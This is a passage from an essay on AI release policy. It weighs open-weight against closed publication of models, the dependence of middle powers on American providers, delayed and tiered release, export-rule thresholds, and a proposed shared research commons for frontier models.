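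Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Leicht doubts that middle powers can currently build their own frontier systems. He suggests that they offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. That gives the country some leverage over the company, but less over an American president who was willing to let the company lose the data centre.

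Nobody seems to have published the downloads, use and government purchases by country for the months before and after 12 June, which would settle the matter. It would be useful to compare foreign customers with American ones. Both groups lost Fable 5, but only foreigners learned that they could lose access again because of their nationality. If the share of open models rose at the same rate abroad and in the United States before that date, but faster abroad afterwards, the directive would be a likely cause. Kimi K3's success that summer would complicate a simple before-and-after count, but it would affect this comparison less because customers in both groups could download the model.

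### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

Several researchers deny that the only options are to let a few powerful companies control AI or to let dangerous models spread unchecked. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, call this a false dichotomy and worry that people with the same goals are being pushed into opposite camps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which developers open a model in stages, along with technical safeguards and preparation by the rest of society.

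The simplest compromise is to delay publication. Suppose a model would be worth $10 million a month to the public, but has a 5% chance of enabling attacks that cost $2 billion. Six months of testing and repairs would prevent 80% of that harm. Waiting costs $60 million and saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 billion = $80 million, so it is worthwhile. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, waiting prevents little harm and the public loses little, because attackers and the public can both use the rival's model. The developer loses the most, because its users go elsewhere. A company will therefore find it hard to keep delaying if its competitors do not.

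Another compromise allows publication below a certain level of danger. Meta made this kind of judgement about its unsuitable model, although closing a model can also be good business. Governments have tried to write such a level into law. An American export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later abandoned, exempted published weights because their benefits "currently outweigh" the risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. It also exempted closed models weaker than the most powerful open one. This second exemption is sensible in principle, but the limit rises for everyone whenever someone publishes a more powerful open model, so the least cautious publisher in the world sets it. A limit based on tests of what a model can do would avoid this problem if someone other than the developer ran the tests.

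Researchers could also get deep access to frontier models without anyone publishing the weights. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a research commons where the best scientists from many institutions would share the resources needed to work at the frontier. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors in the open, as it did in medicine and aviation. A commons could let outsiders study and retrain powerful models on shared machines, and its staff could still stop an attack. It would need a lot of money, probably from the same companies or governments that people want to be independent of. It would also have to decide whom to admit, and the people it turned away could accuse it of gatekeeping too.
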